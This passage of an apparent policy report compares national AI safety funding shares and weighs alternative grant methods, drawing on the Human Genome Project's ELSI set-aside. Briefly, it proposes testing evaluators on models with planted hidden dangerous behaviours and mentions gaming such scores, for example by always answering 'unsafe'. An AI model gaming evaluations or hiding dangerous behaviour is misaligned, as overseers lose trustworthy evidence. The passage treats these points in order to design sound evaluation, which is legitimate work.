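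The £1.6 billion isn't all for capabilities research. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* mentions up to £137 million for AI-enabled scientific discovery, starting with new drugs, and that work may need only existing models. UKRI also spends money on AI through its general research budget, so the UKRI total is too small. Some of that money may fund safety research, in which case the safety figure is too small as well.

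On any of these counts, Britain's narrow safety share is well above the 0.3% that CAISI's budget represents in the United States, but well below the one third that Bengio and colleagues called for. Counting cyber and biological defence as safety raises the share to only 19% to 24% of the total with repeats removed, although the October package alone would then easily exceed a third.

### Canada

Canada's 2024 budget included an AI package worth about C$2.4 billion, with C$2 billion for computing and C$50 million over five years, or 2.1% of the total, for a new Canadian AI Safety Institute. Most of the rest was for helping companies adopt AI and retraining workers. The budget also offered C$5.1 million for an office to enforce a proposed AI law, which raises the safety share to 2.3% on the middle definition, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. The share depends heavily on how the computing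 is counted. Without the C$2 billion, the institute would have 12% of what remains. If safety researchers instead got a twentieth of the computing, their portion would be worth C$100 million, twice the institute's own budget. Announcing computing and the institute together also makes crowding out hard to judge. If the government had been less enthusiastic about AI, it might have spent the C$50 million on something else, in which case the boom in computing helped safety.

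### India

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, then about $1.25 billion (a crore is ten million). Unusually, it published a sum for each part:

| Part of the mission | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, for developing Indian models | 1,971 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | 18.7% |
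| Skills | 883 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 200 | 1.9% |
| Administration | 103 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

India's AI mission budgets about $2.5 million for safety over five years, which covers subjects such as bias and privacy as well as the testing of advanced models. Safety's share is clearly small, but the budget is only weak evidence that spending on computing caused this, even though the mission has a fixed total. Doubling the safety budget would have taken less than half a percent of the money for computing. Officials could easily have found that, so they probably chose a low figure because they didn't see safety as a priority or didn't expect many good proposals.

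### Other governments

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 counted more than A$460 million of existing government funding for AI. The government also committed A$29.9 million to a new AI Safety Institute. The institute's share is about 6%, though the two sums may cover different years.

In its 2024 budget, Singapore promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, skills and industry. Its safety institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, a university centre that received S$50 million in 2022. That is about 5% of the AI budget, but the figure overstates safety's share because the centre got its money before the five years began and also works on privacy technology.

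The European Commission says it spends about €1 billion a year on AI through its Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law for general-purpose models, offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for technical help with safety. That would be 0.9% of the Commission's annual AI spending if the work took one year, or 0.3% a year if it took three. Both percentages exclude the office's own staff, any safety projects within the research programmes and national governments' spending, so the share for the whole EU could be quite different.

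Japan announced in 2024 that it would provide more than ¥10 trillion for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030. The sum includes financial guarantees as well as grants, and chip factories are so expensive that any safety body's budget would be tiny by comparison. If the Japanese AI Safety Institute received ¥30 billion over the period (an invented figure), its share would be about 0.3%.

South Korea's president asked for ₩10.1 trillion for AI in 2026, about three times the previous year's budget. The country opened a safety institute in November 2024 as part of a public electronics laboratory, so the institute's funding may be hard to separate from the laboratory's.

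China's spending on AI safety is the hardest to estimate because money for AI comes from ministries, provinces, cities and state-backed investment funds, and there is no reliable official total. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, is a network of existing institutions, which probably pay for much of the work from their own budgets. In ETO's data, about 1.5% of China's AI articles are on safety, but this doesn't show what share of the money goes to safety.

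The table compares these figures, using the narrow definition where possible. Most date from a programme's announcement, and later budgets may have changed them.

| Place | AI budget | Safety body or programme | Years covered | Source of the figures | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £3.0–3.9 billion | £360 million | Mostly 2026–30; some periods unknown | Announcements, 2025–26 | 9–12% |
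| Australia | A$460 million, plus the institute | A$29.9 million | Unclear | National AI Plan, 2025 | About 6% |
| Singapore | S$1 billion | S$50 million | Five years for AI; safety money dates from 2022 | 2024 budget and 2022 grant | About 5% |
| Canada | C$2.4 billion | C$50 million | Five years | 2024 budget | 2.1% |
| European Commission | €1 billion a year | €9 million in contracts | Unclear for the contracts | Commission programmes and 2025 tender | 0.3–0.9% |
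| India | ₹10,372 crore | ₹20 crore | Five years | Cabinet approval, 2024 | 0.2% |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion, including chips | None found | To fiscal 2030 | 2024 announcement | Unknown |
| South Korea | ₩10.1 trillion | None found | 2026 | Budget request | Unknown |
| China | No reliable total | None found | – | – | Unknown |

### Does rewarding demonstrated capacity go with a low safety share?

Britain has the highest safety share in the table, even though Research England distributes about two thirds of its quality-related funding according to past research performance. This doesn't fit the claim that rewarding demonstrated capacity crowds out safety research. If the claim were right, the countries that reward such capacity most strongly should tend to have the lowest safety shares.

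We can't learn much from Britain alone, and it is hard to compare other countries with it because there is no common measure of how strongly a funding system rewards demonstrated capacity. Canada's federal government, for example, relies more on grants for individual projects, but reviewers also consider applicants' records. It isn't obvious whether that rewards demonstrated capacity more or less than the British formula does.

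Even with a perfect measure, there would be too few cases to test the claim. Only five countries in the table have a usable share, and five countries can be ordered in 120 ways. If the two things were unrelated, there would still be a 1 in 120 chance of getting the exact order the claim predicts. The chance of getting either that order or one with a single pair of neighbours swapped would be 5 in 120, or about 4%. Nearly every country would therefore have to be in the right place for the pattern to be convincing.

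The shares aren't accurate enough to rank the countries. Australia's 6% and Singapore's 5% could easily switch order if we knew the exact periods they cover. Canada's share rises from 2% to 12% when we leave out computing, which would put it above both unless their totals shrank similarly.

Other differences between Britain and India could each explain more of the gap in their safety shares than how they award research grants. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and has major AI laboratories in London. India is much poorer and had to buy computing that richer countries already owned.

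Britain's university funding formula has little to do with AISI's budget, which ministers set separately. Britain could make the formula much harsher without cutting AISI's funding, although young safety groups at British universities might well suffer.

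## Funding methods that do not depend on past results

A funder who worries about missing good safety work can give out money in other ways. Each of these methods weakens one link in the chain or reduces crowding out directly:

| Method | What it weakens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Selection | Safety proposals compete only with each other |
| Dedicated institute | Selection | Ministers give it a budget, so it doesn't have to win grants |
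| Lottery among good proposals | Reward | A better record doesn't help once a proposal is in the draw |
| Long grants with room to fail | Compounding | One bad result doesn't end the funding |
| Benchmarks, prizes and staged grants | Visibility | Newcomers get a chance to show what they can do |
| Charges on AI developers | Crowding out | The money doesn't come out of the research budget |

### The Human Genome Project's set-aside

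The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, had one of the best-documented set-asides in science. In October 1988 James Watson, the first head of the project at the NIH, announced that part of its budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. The money paid for a programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), in which researchers asked, for example, whether insurers and employers would discriminate against people because of their genetic test results.

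The NIH's genome centre initially gave the programme 3% of its budget, then 5% from 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) and *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. The U.S. Department of Energy, the NIH's American partner in the project, stayed at 3%, which is why its *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues* gives a range of 3% to 5%. In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring the NIH centre to provide "not less than 5 percent".

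That legal minimum has worked much like a maximum. From 2018 to 2021, the genome institute spent 5.1% to 5.4% of its external research budget on the programme each year. Spending still grew with the institute, from $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 to the $23.53 million that ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) gives for 2023. The programme has also lasted, and NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) proposes to reissue its calls for proposals with only minor changes.

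A percentage set-aside has an advantage over a fixed sum if the worry is crowding out. If 5% is reserved for safety, every extra £100 million for an AI programme adds £5 million for safety work. A cut to the programme reduces safety funding at the same rate.

The programme created a research field. Dolan and colleagues say that before it, there was virtually no literature on the social effects of a new technology, apart from some narrow assessments. By September 1991 the NIH centre had funded 25 research grants and ten national conferences. Some of the early work on discrimination contributed to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. In 2020 the programme spent about $4 million, or 18% of its budget, on training new researchers.

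Its results often took years to appear. In 1991 the programme put $1 million into studies of how doctors should offer a test for carriers of the cystic fibrosis gene. Hanna (1995) expected these studies to add little to the policy debate, because the test had meanwhile become cheaper and more accurate and much of the argument had died down. But Boyer and McEwen describe in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* how the findings became the basis for a 1997 NIH conference, whose recommendations two medical colleges used to write guidelines for doctors. Boyer and McEwen helped run the programme, so they aren't neutral, but the guidelines are a concrete result that did not yet exist in 1995.

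### Protected money without influence

Watson may not have wanted the programme to change much. He later said of it, "It kept us from being attacked." Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's working group of outside experts, reported him saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done".

In 1991 the working group asked the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law to protect workers better against genetic discrimination. The agency responded to the group's concerns but adopted none of its recommendations. Hanna thought the programme was badly equipped to influence policy, because the same small staff had to administer grants, organise meetings and write policy papers.

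In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned, complaining that the genome centre was interfering with the group's budget and public positions. The sociologist Troy Duster, who took over temporarily, wanted the group to be independent. He thought it was absurd to split funding 95 to 5 between genome science and the study of its social consequences, and suggested 50:50. After an outside review recommended restructuring the group, its remaining members resigned too.

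Dolan and colleagues take no position on whether Collins meant to curb the group's independence. They note that other federal committees took over much of its policy work. Still, the law protected the programme's 5% throughout the dispute, but not the working group.

The programme did change the genome project at least once. In 1995 it became clear that most of the DNA for the first reference sequence would come from a single person. Genome scientists were not very worried, because they had removed the donor's name, but ELSI researchers pointed out that the donor and their relatives could suffer if somebody identified the donor. Project staff then wrote rules for recruiting more donors and getting their consent. According to Boyer and McEwen, this was the first time the programme's expertise directly affected the genome researchers' daily work, five years after the programme began.

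An AI safety set-aside could easily have the same weakness. It might pay for a good method of detecting deception in AI models while the main programme paid for models whose builders never used the method. The funder could fix this with a rule in the main programme, such as requiring anyone who trains a large model with public money to let a safety team test it.

Set-asides can also waste money. Some critics called the ELSI programme a "welfare program" for bioethicists. If a field has £50 million of set-aside money and only £20 million of good proposals, the funder has to support weak ones or leave money unspent. And a set-aside doesn't help newcomers much if reviewers divide it by track record.

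### Dedicated institutes

An institute with its own budget, such as AISI or CAISI, depends on keeping ministers interested rather than on outscoring capabilities proposals, and ministers' interest can change quickly. Britain planned to hold AISI's budget flat in 2025, then promised a large increase a year later after a series of security incidents. An institute that can't predict its budget will struggle to offer long contracts or start slow research.

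An institute also has to recruit people whom AI companies want. Suppose it has £60 million a year and needs 100 researchers. At £150,000 each, they would cost £15 million and leave £45 million for computing and everything else. If the institute had to match company offers of £400,000, they would cost £40 million and leave only £20 million. (Both salaries are invented.) The institute could borrow staff from companies for a year or two, but some of them would then be testing the products of a past and future employer.

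Independent institutes with long grants would depend less on ministers. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed 25 "X-Labs" to use AI in science, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. Kratsios says X-Labs launched recently and wants the government to use them for problems too large for one university laboratory. IFP would choose them for their scientific vision, leadership and ability to execute, "not just past funding success", so demonstrated capacity would still count.

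Under IFP's plan, no more than 70% of the labs could get a second term, so at least eight of the 25 would lose their grants after seven years, even if all of them had done well. That makes room for newcomers, but it would suit exploratory research better than testing or monitoring, since a government can't sensibly close a good testing institute just because its seven years are up.

### Lotteries

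In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. Reviewers can still use track records to decide who gets into the draw.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has allocated its Small Research Grants by partial randomisation since 2022. About 60% of applications pass the quality check. Applications rose from around 600 a round to more than 1,100, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage won 17% of awards, up from 11%.

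Most of that increase came from a change in who applied, as these researchers' share of applications rose from 13% to 19%. Even if their success rate relative to other applicants had stayed the same, their share of awards would have risen to about 16%. A lottery might similarly attract safety researchers who had assumed they stood no chance. But if the number of awards stays the same, an increase from 600 to 1,100 applicants cuts the average chance of success by almost half. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research will turn out.

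Austria's 1000 Ideas programme offers €50,000 to €175,000 for unusually risky projects lasting up to two years. Reviewers don't see applicants' names. A jury can pick some proposals outright, while others go into a draw. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, conclude that past citations mattered less under the lottery and novelty mattered more. They estimated how an applicant's chance of funding changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each:

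| Applicant's earlier work | Outside the lottery | In the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | −0.2 percentage points | −15.8 percentage points |
| More unusual mixes of disciplines | −2.0 percentage points | +10.5 percentage points |

A fair draw can't favour anybody, so both figures in the last column should be close to zero, but they are large. This may be due to chance or to differences between funding rounds. A gap this large between the two columns in the effect of citations would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

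More importantly, citations made almost no difference outside the lottery either, so there was hardly any bias towards well-cited applicants for the lottery to correct. Hiding applicants' names may already have removed that bias. Anonymity was also more widely accepted for this programme, by 97% of winners and 85% of unsuccessful applicants, compared with 81% and 57% for the lottery. A funder who wants to help safety researchers with thin track records should probably try anonymous review first.

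Some funders draw lots before review. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports that this raised women's chance of success by almost a quarter in one German scheme. Drawing lots first can also save applicants work, which would help small safety groups that have nobody to write long proposals.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants by lottery since 2013, so researchers can compare winners and losers who differ only by luck. Among 88 researchers followed for an average of 3.8 years, winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a plausible range of 0.67 to 1.39. The grants may therefore have increased publication by a fair amount or not at all.

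A lottery for AI safety grants would also have too few participants to measure its effect reliably. If 26% of winners and 20% of losers later got another grant, a trial would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the Alignment Project's first round made 60 awards.

Lotteries also discard some of the information reviewers have about quality. In the earlier model of noisy selection, drawing lots among the best 22% of proposals instead of funding the best 7% would raise safety's share of awards from 15% to 36%, but the average quality of funded projects would fall from 1.39 to 0.94. A lottery makes most sense when reviewers can't tell the proposals in it apart.

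### Longer grants and room to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds biomedical scientists rather than particular projects. During the period covered by *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), it appointed them for five years at a time, was lenient at the first review and let them change direction. The study compared them with similar scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on shorter, more tightly defined NIH grants.

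Scientists appointed to the programme published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have otherwise, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their work before the appointment. This is roughly what one would expect if people with secure funding take more risks.

The institute didn't choose scientists at random, so it may have spotted promise that doesn't show up in the data. It also chooses people who have already done outstanding work. The study is therefore good evidence for giving proven scientists more freedom, but it doesn't show that the same freedom would help a newcomer to AI safety.

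Long grants let the researchers who hold them worry less about one bad result, but they can keep newcomers out. If a fund supports 70 researchers at a time, three-year grants free up about 23 places a year and seven-year grants only ten, so other researchers wait longer for a place.

The Austrian programme gives researchers room to fail without long grants by telling applicants in advance that failure is acceptable. Vingre and colleagues found that about a fifth of award holders said their original approach had failed, while Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* puts the share at about a quarter. Both figures seem low for a programme devoted to risky ideas. Perhaps the projects were safer than they sounded, or researchers were reluctant to call their own work a failure. Nearly two thirds said they had learned something valuable even when their hypotheses were wrong.

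Award holders also reported €47.5 million in later funding, almost three times the €16.3 million the programme had spent. This isn't necessarily a return on the money, because winning once can bring in later funding without any better research, as the Dutch early-career grants showed. Measuring what the Austrian grants achieved would require subtracting what similar applicants won after being turned down. The funder, FWF, plans improvements to the programme, but these depend on its 2027–2029 budget.

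Kratsios recommends longer grants for outstanding American scientists and "golden tickets", which let one reviewer champion an ambitious proposal that the rest of the panel might reject. A golden ticket could be useful for AI safety if only one person on a panel knows the field. It could also let that reviewer fund a friend, so the funder should check afterwards how each reviewer's choices turned out.

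### Making safety results visible

Evaluators find it hard to prove their skill when the models they test have few flaws. A funder could solve this by planting flaws. For example, it could give teams 20 models and ask them to find the ten that have a hidden dangerous behaviour. A team that catches 90% of flaws would find about nine, and a team that catches 30% would find about three. A new group could then prove its skill within a few weeks, without earlier publications.

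The funder could turn this test into a prize. Kratsios favours prizes and other ways of paying for results, which make an applicant's record irrelevant. But entrants pay their own costs upfront. If ten equally good teams compete for £10 million and each spends £800,000, entering is worthwhile on average, because a one-in-ten chance of £10 million is worth £1 million. Nine teams still lose £800,000 each. A company can afford that loss more easily than a university group can, so prizes may favour wealthy entrants instead of those with track records, unless the funder helps with entry costs.

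Teams would have an incentive to optimise for the score in any such test. They might become very good at finding planted flaws that look nothing like natural ones. They might also report a flaw in every model, much as a program can get a respectable R-Judge score by always answering "unsafe". The organisers should therefore penalise false alarms, keep the test models secret and change the kinds of flaw each year. Theoretical work on alignment would still have no obvious way to compete, so a funder who relied too much on prizes would neglect it.

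Staged grants suit more kinds of work. If a funder gave £2 million to each of 20 untested teams, of which five were good, it would spend £40 million. If it instead gave each team £100,000 for a first year, and then another £1.9 million to each of the five good ones, it would spend £11.5 million. This works only if a year is long enough to tell which teams are good.

Milestones should require a fair test, completed on time and fully reported, whatever the result. If a team has to report a positive result to get the rest of its money, it will choose an easy question. The National Human Genome Research Institute already uses short grants in a similar way. Researchers can apply for one to three years of funding to explore an idea or collect early data for a larger study, while bigger projects can run for up to five years.

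### Charging developers

Governments could also fund safety work through a levy on AI companies. A levy of 0.1% on spending on computing and infrastructure would have raised about $5.6 million from Anthropic alone in the second quarter of 2026. Over a year at the same level of spending, it would raise roughly $22 million, more than twice CAISI's 2026 budget. The income would grow as companies spent more on building AI.

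The levy might not raise total spending on safety by the full amount it collects. If it brings in £50 million and the treasury cuts its own safety spending by £40 million, total spending rises by only £10 million. An agency funded by the levy may also hesitate to recommend anything that would shrink the industry. If the agency gives the money to the researchers with the longest publication lists, newcomers will be no better off.

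Legally required audits would give evaluators a steady income without grant panels. Twenty audits a year at $2 million each would bring in $40 million annually. But companies would be paying for existing tests, so the money to develop better ones would have to come from elsewhere. Cautious companies would also probably hire auditors with established names.

Insurance could give companies a financial reason to become safer. Suppose a policy covers up to $10 billion of damage, and there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would use all of it. The insurer expects to pay out $100 million a year, so it has to charge at least that. If better security halves the risk, the insurer can cut the yearly premium by $50 million, and the company saves money if the security costs less than that per year.

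The danger is moral hazard, meaning that a company has less reason to be careful once its insurer carries the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can monitor companies, make them bear part of each loss, and charge risky ones more or refuse to cover them. But insurers sometimes charge too little in order to win customers, and some have encouraged companies to meet requirements only superficially or hide information.

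Trout's proposed compulsory insurance would cover only catastrophes, because customers can already punish a company for ordinary product faults by going elsewhere. He would also bar companies from meeting the requirement through an insurer they own, since they would then be insuring themselves. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which stands to gain from such a rule, although it did not fund the article.

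The 1% in the example is the weak point, because insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to calculate it from. The fair premium would be $10 million if the real risk is 0.1%, and $500 million if the risk is 5%. An insurer unsure of the risk would want good evaluations before setting a price, so compulsory insurance could create paying customers for safety research. It would probably help testing and security more than theoretical work, which does little to help insurers set next year's premium.

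### Why track records are still useful

Funders have good reasons to consider applicants' past work. Suppose 100 teams apply and 30 could do the work. In an established field, a check of their records might let through 80% of the capable teams and 20% of the others. That leaves 24 capable teams out of 38, so the chance that a funded team is capable rises from 30% to 63%. A funder shouldn't give up that information without a strong reason when the work is testing dangerous models, where a bad evaluation could do serious harm.

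Aagaard and colleagues list arguments for spreading money more widely, including that reviewers can't identify the most promising projects. This is also a reason to consider applicants' records, since reviewers who can't tell whether an idea will work can at least check whether the applicant finished the last project. Many of the Austrian researchers who liked anonymous review for small grants thought funders needed to know an applicant's qualifications and experience before awarding larger ones.

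A safety field can also build its own record, and the genome programme shows how much that can matter. Congress named patents as a concern in the 1993 law, and the programme paid for some early research on them. According to Boyer and McEwen, the programme had a major influence on patent policy only after it set up research centres in 2004 and found a team that understood the science, law and economics. Its work later informed a government report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics, a company that had patented human genes.

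But a new field needs money before it has a record. If only 40% of the capable teams in the example have had a chance to build a record, 12 of them pass the same check and 18 fail. Fourteen teams that can't do the work still pass, so fewer than half of the teams that pass are capable. The genome programme could find an experienced team after 2004 because it had been paying people to study these questions since 1990, when hardly anyone had a record in them.
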